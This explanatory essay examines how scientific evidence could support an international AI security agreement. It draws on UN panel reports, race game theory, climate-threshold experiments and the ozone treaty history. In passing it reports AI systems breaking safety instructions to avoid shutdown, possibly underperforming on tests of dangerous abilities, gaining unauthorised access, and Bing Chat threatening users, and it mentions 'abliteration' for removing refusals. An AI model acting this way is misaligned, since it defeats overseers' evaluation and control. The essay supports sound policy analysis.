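# Scientific evidence for international agreement on AI security, and the role of academic research

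## What states would have to agree on, and what science can supply

AI security is protection against serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI), whether because people misuse a system, its operators lose control of it, or someone steals it or tampers with it. An international agreement on AI security would be a legally binding or voluntary commitment between governments to limits or safeguards for the most advanced systems. As of late 2026, no such agreement binds the countries that build these systems.

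Pressure for an international agreement has grown quickly. At the opening week of the UN General Assembly in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On 21 September, leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). On 9 November, nine heads of state and government and the chief executives of nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks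 worldwide* (2026).

The September call and the Paris declaration both ask for independent evaluation of advanced models. Neither specifies a test, a numerical limit or a method of inspection, which are the parts of an agreement that depend most on research.

### Three meanings of "AI security"

Engineers often use "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from attack, such as the theft of a model's weights (the billions of numbers, learned in training, that make up the model) or an outsider slipping corrupted examples into the training data. Testing institutes and regulators more often mean protecting people from AI, such as from a criminal who uses it to plan a cyberattack or from a system that acts against its operators' instructions. Defence ministries are likely to mean national security, including military advantage and dependence on foreign suppliers.

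An agreement would have to cover both protecting AI systems and protecting people. The two overlap, because a thief who steals a model can remove its safeguards and use it to cause harm. National security makes agreement harder, because a state that treats AI as a source of advantage has a reason to keep its own test results secret and to distrust those a rival publishes. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed, states that countries increasingly need computing power inside their borders for autonomy, leverage and national security, and that security considerations will probably restrict access to the most powerful models. The General Assembly limited the panel to the non-military domain, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on its work.

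Translation adds to the confusion. Chinese has a single word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. A Chinese official who speaks of AI *anquan* may mean a model that misbehaves, a network under attack or the security of the state, and the translator has to choose between "safety" and "security". The French presidency used the single noun *sécurité* in the French title of the November text, *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), but called it the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) in English. By 23 November, dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* had shortened this to the Paris Call for "AI Security".

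English-speaking governments have also changed the terms they use. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US Department of Commerce turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" without adding "security". Both bodies continued to test advanced models, so their names are a poor guide to their work. At the Barbados summit, Guterres listed common terminology and comparable assessments among the things needed, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

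### Frontier models: who builds them and who can test them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and summarise a contract, whereas a task-specific system does one job, such as reading retinal scans. A model loses its frontier status as newer models overtake it. Developers train frontier models on vast quantities of text, images and code, using large clusters of specialised chips that few organisations can afford.

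AI development is concentrated in the United States and China, according to the UN panel's figures for 2025. The United States had about 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China 35 and those everywhere else 13. Private firms accounted for 91% of these models. "Notable" models are a wider class than frontier models, and the count of known supercomputers omits any that a government or company has kept hidden. The supply chain is even more concentrated. The panel describes steps where one supplier holds 80% or more of the world market, and names ASML for the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC for making the chips and Nvidia for designing them.

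This concentration helps negotiators because a limit that two governments and a dozen or so companies accepted would cover most of the frontier. It also means that the parties with the most to lose from a limit hold most of the knowledge about what their systems can do. Neither the United States nor China had signed the September call when Finland published it, and neither signed the Paris declaration on 9 November.

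Most other states cannot check developers' claims for themselves, partly because they lack access. Companies largely design the safety tests of their own models, and government experts mainly receive the results that developers choose to share. Some promising methods involve reading a model's internal activity as it answers, but outside testers can use them on a closed model only if the developer grants deeper access than usual. The panel also found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack people with the technical expertise to assess frontier models. It cites a count by the UN's trade and development body of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

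Using another country's results only partly solves the problem, because models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, and misuse differs from place to place. The United Nations panel gives the example of an AI-assisted scam in East Africa that runs through mobile-money platforms in local languages, where safeguards built for other patterns of use may not work. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of AI chips, which would ease the shortage of hardware but not the shortage of trained evaluators.

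Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, are a partial exception. A state with enough chips and skilled staff can examine one without asking the developer. But the developer cannot monitor what others do with the copies or recall them.

### Four factual questions

Suppose two governments that distrust each other want to limit AI models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Before either signs, its negotiators will want to know whether the danger is real and how large it is, whether both sides can measure it the same way, whether the proposed safeguards work, and whether each side could detect cheating by the other. Different kinds of research can help answer each of these questions.

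States can judge the size of the danger from controlled studies and records of real incidents. A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do. An uplift study measures how much AI help improves people's performance on a task, compared with a group that works without it. Incident records show what has happened outside the laboratory, where the evidence is stronger for some dangers than for others. The United Nations panel treats criminal use of AI in cyberattacks as documented fact, but its evidence that systems break safety instructions to avoid being shut down comes from laboratory settings. The September call's signatories state that capable systems have recently gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

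Measuring AI models the same way in every country is difficult. Researchers address this through joint tests, in which institutes from several countries run a common method on the same models. One difficulty is that tests become less useful as models improve. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Once every leading model scores near the top, a test can no longer distinguish between them, and a treaty that named it would need amending. Models can also memorise published answers. Some appear to recognise when they are being tested, so a model might underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, either on its own account or because someone instructed it to. The Paris signatories agreed to publish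 the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, a modest step that would let outsiders compare results.

Whether safeguards work is a separate question from how capable a model is. Safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its input and output, and mechanisms to shut it down. Researchers test them by attacking them (red-teaming) and by monitoring models after release. The panel judges that developers have the most power to prevent misuse when they keep a model's weights to themselves, but that their means are insufficient even then, and that they have almost none for open-weight models. The signatories of the Paris declaration acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", a technique for editing out a model's tendency to refuse.

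Verification research looks for ways to check compliance, such as confirming how much computing power a data centre has used for training without exposing commercial or military secrets. Few such methods exist in practice. Leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but the United Nations panel points out that the companies define those thresholds themselves and no outsider verifies them. The September call asks UN members to explore an international institution that could "enable verification".

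Answering one of these questions well does not remove the need to answer the others. Two governments might accept the same estimate of a danger and still refuse a limit because neither could tell whether the other was complying. But if governments wait until all the answers are firm, it may be too late to act, a problem known as the evidence dilemma. Research can estimate the chance of a disaster and the cost of preventing it, but how much risk to tolerate and who should pay are not factual questions, and governments have to settle them.

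### Evidence, synthesis and consensus

Research results do not reach negotiators by themselves. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) distinguishes three tasks that people often conflate. The first is producing evidence, which universities, companies and journalists all do. The second is synthesis, which means sorting through that evidence and summarizing it. The third is consensus formation, in which a field works out what its experts accept and where they still differ.

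Producing evidence, synthesizing it and building consensus are separate tasks, and doing a lot of one does not accomplish the others. NeurIPS, the leading annual conference on AI research, received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025, yet Bommasani notes that evidence on something as basic as what people use AI models for remains very thin. He regards the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote with the backing of 30 countries, as the best synthesis available. He found no proper mechanism for building consensus and proposed that NeurIPS supply one.

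He wrote before the UN panel took shape, and the panel now does part of this work. Its task is to synthesise existing research and record both agreement and disagreement. The July report represents a "broad consensus" among the panel's 40 members, who were carefully chosen from over 2,600 applicants and none of whom has to endorse every point. This consensus is valuable to a diplomat who needs a common text to start from, but it is weaker evidence of what the field as a whole believes.

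Some researchers doubt that AI experts can reach a meaningful consensus. Some experts expect machines to replace all human labour within a few years, while others regard AI as an important but normal technology. Bommasani replies that people who disagree about the future can still agree on narrower matters, such as which tests are trustworthy or what would reduce their uncertainty. This seems right for the questions negotiators ask, since most of them are narrow, but it helps less with the largest risks, where experts disagree most.

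Scientific consensus, in his definition, is "a general agreement among experts in a scientific field" that rests on rigorous evidence built up over time, whereas agreement between governments is a decision about what to do. Either can exist without the other. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report safety-test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, although researchers had not settled whether the amount of computing is a good guide to risk. On climate change, scientists reached a consensus, but governments still had to bargain over targets.

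The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988, links science and politics while keeping them separate. Governments go through the summary of each major report line by line, and the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science. Governments that have approved a text this way find it harder to dispute later. One drawback is that searching for wording everyone accepts can obscure the extreme possibilities, which are the ones that worry many governments about AI.

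In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes a fragile balance: governments want assessments that take political realities into account, while scientists must be free from political influence to be credible. The United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* adds that reporting on AI needs to be faster than traditional panels have managed.

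### The main international bodies

Several bodies now do some of this work or give governments a place to discuss it:

- The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted principles for trustworthy AI in 2019 and maintains a database of AI incidents.
- The G7 launched the Hiroshima process in 2023, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.
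- The AI summits, which bring together heads of government, companies and researchers, began in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025.
- The International AI Safety Report, an expert review that came out of the 2023 summit, first appeared in 2025, and its second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, followed in February 2026.
- The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a binding convention on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in September 2024.
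- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which government testing institutes founded in November 2024 under another name, works on making evaluations comparable across countries.
- China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025.
- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established on 26 August 2025, produces annual assessments and has no power to regulate.
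- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution created, is a forum for all UN members to discuss the panel's findings, with a first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

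## When shared evidence makes agreement between states easier

Governments set up expert panels partly because they hope that states which accept the same facts will agree more easily. Political scientists and economists have studied whether this happens, mostly in environmental policy and arms control. Shared facts often help, but some knowledge has no effect on cooperation and some harms it.

### How experts change what states want

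Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, argued that leaders who do not understand a problem turn to an epistemic community to work out their country's interests. An epistemic community is a network of professionals whom others recognise as experts and whose knowledge bears on policy. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging whether a claim is valid, and a practical project to which they apply their skills.

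Members of an epistemic community need not be natural scientists. Haas classes economists as a whole as a profession, but Keynesians could form an epistemic community because they also agree on what governments ought to do. A lobby may want the same policy as the experts, but Haas expects the experts, unlike the lobby, to withdraw from the debate if new findings undermine their causal beliefs.

The process starts when a government cannot foresee the consequences of its choices and its success depends on what other governments do. It then looks for experts who can explain the problem. From them, leaders learn which options exist, and this can change what they think their country needs. Some of the experts take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their views remain influential after the first request for advice. When experts with the same beliefs advise several governments,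 those governments' policies tend to converge. Haas expects experts to have the most influence after a crisis or a failed policy, and on subjects so new that leaders have no firm views.

Haas also set limits on the theory. How far states follow the experts depends on the distribution of power among those states. When the evidence is ambiguous and the experts split into factions, politics tends to decide the policy. Governments that agree on the evidence can still choose different policies. As examples, he cites studies of how the United States and Britain regulated the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin, and how the United States and Canada regulated the weedkiller alachlor. Leaders can also use expert advice to justify what they already wanted, or treat a probability estimate as a reason to watch and wait. The theory explains why experts have influence but does not establish whether they are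 right.

The evidence that expert communities help states agree is narrower than the idea's reputation suggests. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that most later research examined only groups of scientists and single cases. A study of one success cannot show how often experts agreed and governments ignored them. Haas had called for comparisons between countries where an expert community was active and countries where it was not.

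Experts may not need to agree on everything. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traced the idea of nuclear arms control to an American expert community made up of several factions with some common ground. This is encouraging for a field as divided as AI. But AI only partly meets Haas's conditions. Leaders are uncertain about it and the field is new, but governments also see it as a source of national power. The special issue's study of the economic settlement between Britain and the United States after the Second World War found that expert agreement was possible only in areas removed from political struggle.

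### A worked example: restraint or racing

Haas's theory describes how evidence reaches leaders. A simple model illustrates how that evidence can then affect their choices. Suppose that states A and B are both developing advanced AI, and each must choose between restraint and racing. A state that chooses restraint loses 10 in revenue and delayed benefits. If both choose restraint, there is no disaster. If either races, there is a probability *p* of a disaster in which each state loses 100. A state that races while the other holds back also gains 5. These numbers are only illustrative.

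State A can expect the following results:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | −10 | −10 − 100*p* |
| **A races** | 5 − 100*p* | −100*p* |

If A is sure that B will restrain, A gets −10 from restraint and 5 − 100*p* from racing, so restraint is better only if *p* exceeds 0.15. If A is sure that B will race, A faces the same risk of disaster whatever it does. Restraint then lowers A's payoff by 10, so racing is better at every value of *p*. Mutual racing is therefore an equilibrium however dangerous the technology is, meaning that neither state gains by changing its choice alone.

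When *p* lies between 0.10 and 0.15, the states are in a prisoners' dilemma, in which both would be better off if neither raced, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Above 0.15 they are in a coordination game, in which each prefers to match the other's choice. Evidence that raised both states' estimates of *p* from 0.12 to 0.2 would remove the temptation to cheat a partner that was keeping its word, but not the fear that the partner was cheating.

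The model can include that fear. Let *q* be A's estimate of the probability that B will restrain. On average, A then gets −10 − 100*p*(1 − *q*) from restraint and 5*q* − 100*p* from racing. Restraint is better for A if *q*(100*p* − 5) is more than 10. When *p* is above 0.15, A should therefore restrain only if *q* is more than 10/(100*p* − 5).

| Probability of disaster (*p*) | Confidence in the other's restraint that A needs (*q*) |
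|---|---|
| 0.12 | No level is enough |
| 0.20 | More than 0.67 |
| 0.30 | More than 0.40 |
| 0.50 | More than 0.22 |

Evidence of danger and evidence of compliance can therefore partly substitute for each other. A state that puts the risk at 0.2 and the chance of its rival's restraint at 0.5 should race. Its decision would change if a study raised its estimate of the risk above 0.25, or if monitoring raised its confidence in the rival above 0.67. But neither kind of evidence can fully replace the other. If the risk is below 0.15, even perfect monitoring does not make restraint worthwhile, and even if disaster is certain, a state must put the chance of its rival's restraint above 0.105.

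The example also shows why the evidence has to be shared. Suppose A puts the risk at 0.3 but sees only a 30% chance that B accepts the evidence, and B will race unless it does. A's confidence that B will hold back is then at most 0.3, but A needs confidence of 0.4 to hold back itself. A therefore races, even though it believes the danger is serious. A is in the same position if it keeps its assessment secret or if B suspects A of slanting it.

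Published models of AI races have a similar logic. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing firms. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If firms cannot monitor one another well, the result is a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the others will give way.

Better evidence about the danger may achieve little if governments believe that the winner of a race will dominate the loser. If racing alone gained a state 40 in the example above, instead of 5, restraint would be the best response to restraint only when *p* exceeded 0.5. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states choosing between a pause and a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It varies the winner's advantage from none to total and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

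### What laboratory games show about uncertainty

Both states in the example know what triggers the disaster, but real negotiators often do not, and experiments with real money suggest that this uncertainty matters a great deal. The experiments build on theory from Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, which showed that if avoiding a catastrophe is worth far more than it costs, the threat of catastrophe can itself enforce a treaty.

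Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the idea on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to buy poker chips for the group. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Each player received €0.05 for every chip bought by anyone in the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every player lost a further sum, taken from a separate €20 fund so that nobody lost their own money. The players did not know that the chips stood for cuts in emissions. Before buying, each player proposed a non-binding target for the group and made a non-binding pledge to contribute.

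In the simplest version the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 per player, and missing it cost each player €15. In another version the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, and a computerised spinning wheel settled it after play. In another the wheel chose the threshold, from 100 to 200 chips. A final version left both to the wheel. Ten groups played each version, with these results:

| What players did not know | Groups that avoided disaster | Average chips per group | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
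|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 150.9 | 98% |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 155.5 | 98% |
| Threshold | 0 of 10 | 77.2 | 18% |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 79.9 | 25% |

When players knew the threshold, the only two failures occurred because individuals gave far less than they had pledged. Players who did not know it proposed a higher group target, averaging 166 chips against 152 in the simplest version, but then bought about half as many as they had proposed.

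The players' incentives explain the collapse. When the threshold is 150 and the nine others have each bought 15 chips, a player's own 15 chips cost €6, and withholding them brings a loss of at least €10. Buying them is therefore worthwhile even when the exact size of the loss is uncertain. But when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from the lower risk and a €0.05 return, but the chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole, so each player would prefer that someone else buy it.

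Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated that cooperation in this game should fail once the range of possible thresholds is wider than 15.8 chips. They tested five ranges, all centred on 150, with 500 students. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four out of ten groups guaranteed that they would avoid disaster, and the other six kept at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. When the threshold lay between 140 and 160, no group avoided disaster. The share of players who gave at least what they had pledged fell from 80% to 55% between these two conditions. The figures for the known threshold and the widest range match those of the 2012 experiment, so only the three ranges between them seem to provide new evidence.

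Research may progress for a long time without bringing any benefit, which is discouraging for those who fund it. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 removed four-fifths of the uncertainty but did not help any group avoid disaster. However, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* notes in its review of the experiments that groups cooperate more when they know a dangerous threshold exists somewhere than when there is no threshold.

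Barrett and Dannenberg think climate diplomacy follows the same pattern. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, governments recognised the scientific view that warming should stay below 2°C, then made voluntary pledges that were almost certain to miss that limit. Where scientists cannot locate the threshold, the two economists recommend changing the incentives directly. A treaty can restrict trade with countries that stay out, as the ozone agreement did, or set technical standards that become more useful to each country as others adopt them, as the agreement on oil pollution from tankers did.

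For AI, the threshold would be how capable or widely available a model must be before a disaster becomes likely. Nobody can state it nearly as precisely as the games required. If the results apply to AI, research that locates this threshold should help negotiators more than research that refines estimates of the damage.

These results may not carry over to agreements between states on AI. The players were students with identical resources and small sums at stake, and they played for real only once. A few states with very different capabilities dominate AI, and they deal with one another year after year. Doubt about the size of the loss was harmless in the games partly because even the smallest possible loss was large. It would matter more between governments if one of them thought that the disaster might not happen at all. Diplomats also cannot supply the missing threshold simply by agreeing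 on a number. Crossing a limit chosen for convenience does not set off a catastrophe, so the limit needs some other penalty to enforce it.

### When more knowledge makes agreement harder

Sometimes states learn from research that they have less reason to cooperate than they thought. Haas gives the example of international commodity agreements, where experts came to agree that cooperation would not bring joint gains, and efforts to coordinate policy collapsed. If the experts were right, states lost nothing. But the economists Charles Kolstad and Alistair Ulph found in their models of environmental treaties that learning can make even a worthwhile agreement harder to reach.

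The two-state example shows how this might happen, although it is much simpler than their models. Suppose both states think that *p* is equally likely to be 0.12 or 0.28. The average is 0.2, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium, with an expected loss of 10 for each state. Now a study reveals the true value. If it is 0.28, restraint holds and the expected loss is still 10. If it is 0.12, each state is tempted to race, and once both do, each faces an expected loss of 12. Calculated before the result is known, each state's expected loss therefore rises from 10 to 11 with the study, because the result may end a mutually beneficial agreement that depended on uncertainty.

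This result depends on the states already trusting each other. If each thinks the other is only 50% likely to show restraint, both race without the study, with an expected loss of 20. With the study, they restrain themselves when the findings are bad and race when they are mild, which lowers the expected loss to 11. So the same research helps states that distrust each other, even though it harms states that already trust each other. Relations between the United States and China look more like the low-trust case, which is a reason to give less weight to the theoretical warnings about learning.

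Knowing a rival's strength can also make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams that can cut safety precautions to build a powerful AI sooner. They found that the danger grows as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities, since a team that discovers a close rival has a strong reason to cut precautions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, who study races between states, also find that such information can raise the risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes a related mechanism, in which a frontrunner that is confident of its lead may choose to race, while technological uncertainty can leave neither side sure of winning. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe development.

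These results create a problem for AI agreements, because a test that reveals how dangerous a model is may also reveal how advanced it is. A government could learn from a rival's safety report that it has fallen behind. Inspectors could reduce this risk by reporting whether a model stays within an agreed limit and withholding its score. This would give each state some evidence of compliance without ranking the competitors, though states would have to trust the inspectors more.

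### How much evidence to wait for

Governments also have to decide when the evidence is good enough to act on. They face an "evidence dilemma" because they could wait too long, but early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, as the International AI Safety Report notes.

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued, in an article on science- and evidence-based AI policy, that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. The case for this view is that restrictions have drawbacks and speculative fears can justify almost any of them. California Governor Gavin Newsom reasoned similarly when he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

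Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that setting a high bar for evidence leads to systematic neglect of certain risks, because the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, fixed the problem after its Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023, but never published a report on the causes. Researchers also find some harms much easier to measure than others, and there is no record of an unprecedented disaster until it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, so a regulator who counted only past failures would have judged it safe.

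Casper and colleagues also object to who produces the evidence. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades calling for more research to delay regulation, and Casper and colleagues see a risk of the same tactic in AI. They point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had company affiliations that it did not list. This is a fair complaint about disclosure, but it does not show that the article's argument is wrong.

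They propose that governments start with regulation that helps officials identify and study risks. They list 15 such measures and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do substantially more of this. They think demanding proof makes little sense when it blocks the rules that would produce the proof.

The two camps have moved closer on this point. In July 2025 Bommasani and 19 co-authors, several of them from the earlier group, published a longer statement in the journal *Science*. They acknowledged that industries had used appeals to evidence to justify inaction, cited Casper and colleagues, and listed several authors' ties to companies. They asked governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release and give independent researchers legal protection.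 They still put weight on marginal risk, whereas Casper and colleagues note that any forecast of it is partly speculative.

The remaining disagreement is about measures that require large sacrifices, such as limits on development. The two-state example suggests that "wait for proof" is too strict a rule for these measures. Suppose a state thinks racing is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 40% risk of disaster. Its average estimate of the risk is 20%, so even without proof, restraint is the better choice if the state is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will hold back too. But the example doesn't support acting early and alone, because a state that holds back alone loses 10 and leaves the risk unchanged. If restraint meant losing 30, the same state would do better to race even if it trusted its rival completely.

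Governments also have different standards of proof, which makes agreement harder. The *Science* paper notes that health policy relies mainly on randomised trials and observational data, while economic policy also accepts theory and forecasts. Two governments could read the same study of AI and disagree about whether it counts as evidence. The paper suggests if-then protocols, in which the parties agree in advance what they will do if particular evidence appears. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive, or whether it ever will, can still agree on how to respond if it does.

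Another advantage for rival states is that they would negotiate before knowing which of them the limit would restrict first. They would still need a trigger that both could measure in the same way, and each would have to believe that the other would report it when it occurred.

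## How scientists helped states agree on ozone and nuclear testing

Near the end of the twentieth century, governments concluded two agreements on dangers that only specialists could measure, one on gases that destroy the ozone layer and one on nuclear tests. They signed the ozone agreement before scientists had confirmed the cause of the damage. Scientists spent two decades designing and trying out a system to monitor nuclear tests, mostly while no multilateral negotiations were under way. The treaty that adopted their system is still not in force.

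### Ozone: an agreement before the proof

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet radiation that damages DNA and can cause cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are artificial gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and plastic foam because they are stable, non-flammable and cheap. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs could damage the ozone layer because they are so stable. CFCs do not break down in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation splits them and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom breaks up an ozone molecule and emerges from the reaction cycle unchanged, so it can destroy thousands more.

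The main findings and decisions came in this order:

| Date | Findings | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis | |
| Late 1970s | | The United States bans CFCs in most spray cans |
| March 1985 | | Vienna Convention: states agree to cooperate, with no binding cuts |
| May 1985 | Farman and colleagues report severe ozone loss over Antarctica | |
| 1986 | A large international assessment appears | DuPont accepts limits on CFCs; talks on cuts begin |
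| 16 September 1987 | | Montreal Protocol: states agree to halve CFC use by the end of the 1990s |
| Two weeks later | An Antarctic expedition reports high chlorine and record ozone loss | |
| March 1988 | Ozone Trends Panel reports losses over the northern hemisphere | DuPont announces that it will stop making CFCs |
| June 1990 | | Governments agree in London to phase out CFCs by 2000 |

The evidence available to the Montreal Protocol's negotiators was weaker than the treaty's reputation suggests. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, the former chief American negotiator Benedick (2005) recalled that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. Computer models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years if emissions stayed at existing levels. The few available measurements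 of ultraviolet radiation at ground level showed a decrease.

Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey had found that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay, Antarctica, was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. They hesitated to publish because the result seemed hard to believe. According to Benedick, American and Japanese satellite data had not revealed the drop because the software rejected readings so far below what the models predicted. During the talks, most scientists treated the ozone hole as an anomaly because the models could not explain it and it might have had natural causes.

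Scientific confirmation came after states had signed the Montreal Protocol. While diplomats were settling the last compromises, an expedition was measuring the Antarctic stratosphere with balloons, satellites and two research aircraft. Six months later the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group that reviewed all the earlier measurements, found small but significant ozone losses over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan between 1969 and 1986. Benedick states that the panel implicated CFCs "beyond dispute", whereas Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, maintains that it agreed on the decline but not on its causes. The panel itself held man-made chlorine mainly responsible for the loss over Antarctica, but wrote only that CFCs might explain all or part of the loss in the northern hemisphere.

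### Experts, framing and the interests of industry

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Peter Haas used this case to support his theory of epistemic communities. Drawing on more than 35 interviews, he concluded that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials had shaped both the timing and the strictness of the controls. Its members gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and gained influence over the channels through which officials made decisions. In his account, their most important success was winning over the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, because this changed the choices open to everyone else.

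The political scientist Karen Litfin doubted that the evidence could have had this effect by itself. In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), she argued that the same findings could support opposite policies, depending on who interpreted them and how. A review on the India Environment Portal says that her approach treats knowledge and power as shaping each other, and that the theory of epistemic communities gives only a partial picture. The ozone hole illustrates her point. Negotiators had no agreed explanation for it, but as Grundmann notes, the word "hole" replaced the image of a fabric slowly wearing thin and made the problem seem urgent. The two accounts overlap, since Litfin also gives a small group of experts much of the credit.

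Scientists did a great deal to narrow the disagreement before the signing. Starting in 1984, about 150 scientists of various nationalities worked for more than a year on a joint assessment of the stratosphere, which ran to nearly 1,100 pages. In 1987 the UN Environment Programme brought modellers together to compare their predictions under different control strategies. Benedick regards this shared data and analysis as the precondition for a political solution. But the European Community and the United States had the same assessment and still disagreed about what to do.

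Commercial interests help to explain the American and European positions on limiting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Five chemical firms in four countries dominated world production. American producers had already lost much of the spray-can market at home, and Grundmann reports they complained that their European competitors had an unfair advantage, which an international limit would remove. The European Community relied largely on data and arguments from its own producers. Benedick's team of American negotiators once found an official Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, the French manufacturer.

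DuPont could also expect to sell the replacements. According to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), the company spent some $70 million on research into substitutes in the late 1970s, then revived the programme in 1986 and came out in favour of international limits. It committed a further $30 million in 1988 and $45 million in 1989. Most of the substitutes were not yet on the market when governments signed. In 1988 observers did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a, a leading substitute for use in refrigeration, before 1993. A year later DuPont announced that it would start production by the end of 1990.

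The order of events suggests that commercial interests determined who moved first, while scientific evidence influenced how far the others followed. DuPont and the European producers had access to the same papers in 1986, but the Europeans resisted controls, and Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the talks. Their differences narrowed after the evidence was confirmed in 1988, a shift that is harder to explain by competition alone. DuPont announced that it would stop producing CFCs within days of the panel's report, and in March 1989 the twelve governments of the European Community agreed to ban the chemicals.

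The treaty's design made it easy to act on the new findings. Independent expert panels regularly reviewed the science, technology and economics, and governments tightened the controls in response. The list of restricted chemicals grew from eight to more than 90. The treaty also limited each country's consumption, which officials could calculate as production plus imports minus exports.

Ozone is in one respect a counterexample to the laboratory games in which groups failed whenever they did not know the threshold for disaster. Nobody had foreseen that ozone over Antarctica would suddenly collapse after chlorine there had more than tripled, from 0.6 to over two parts per billion, but governments still cooperated. The treaty did not depend on fear of a known limit, because cheap alternatives had made joining less expensive and trade restrictions against outsiders had made staying out more expensive.

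Relying on industry for alternatives had a drawback. Falkner notes that governments never seriously considered setting up their own research programmes to find substitutes, so companies' judgement of what was feasible shaped the timetable. Producers made more HCFC-22, a related gas that does less damage to ozone, although scientists warned as early as 1988 that it might soon be unacceptable too.

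### Nuclear testing: from the 1958 experts to the 1986 stations

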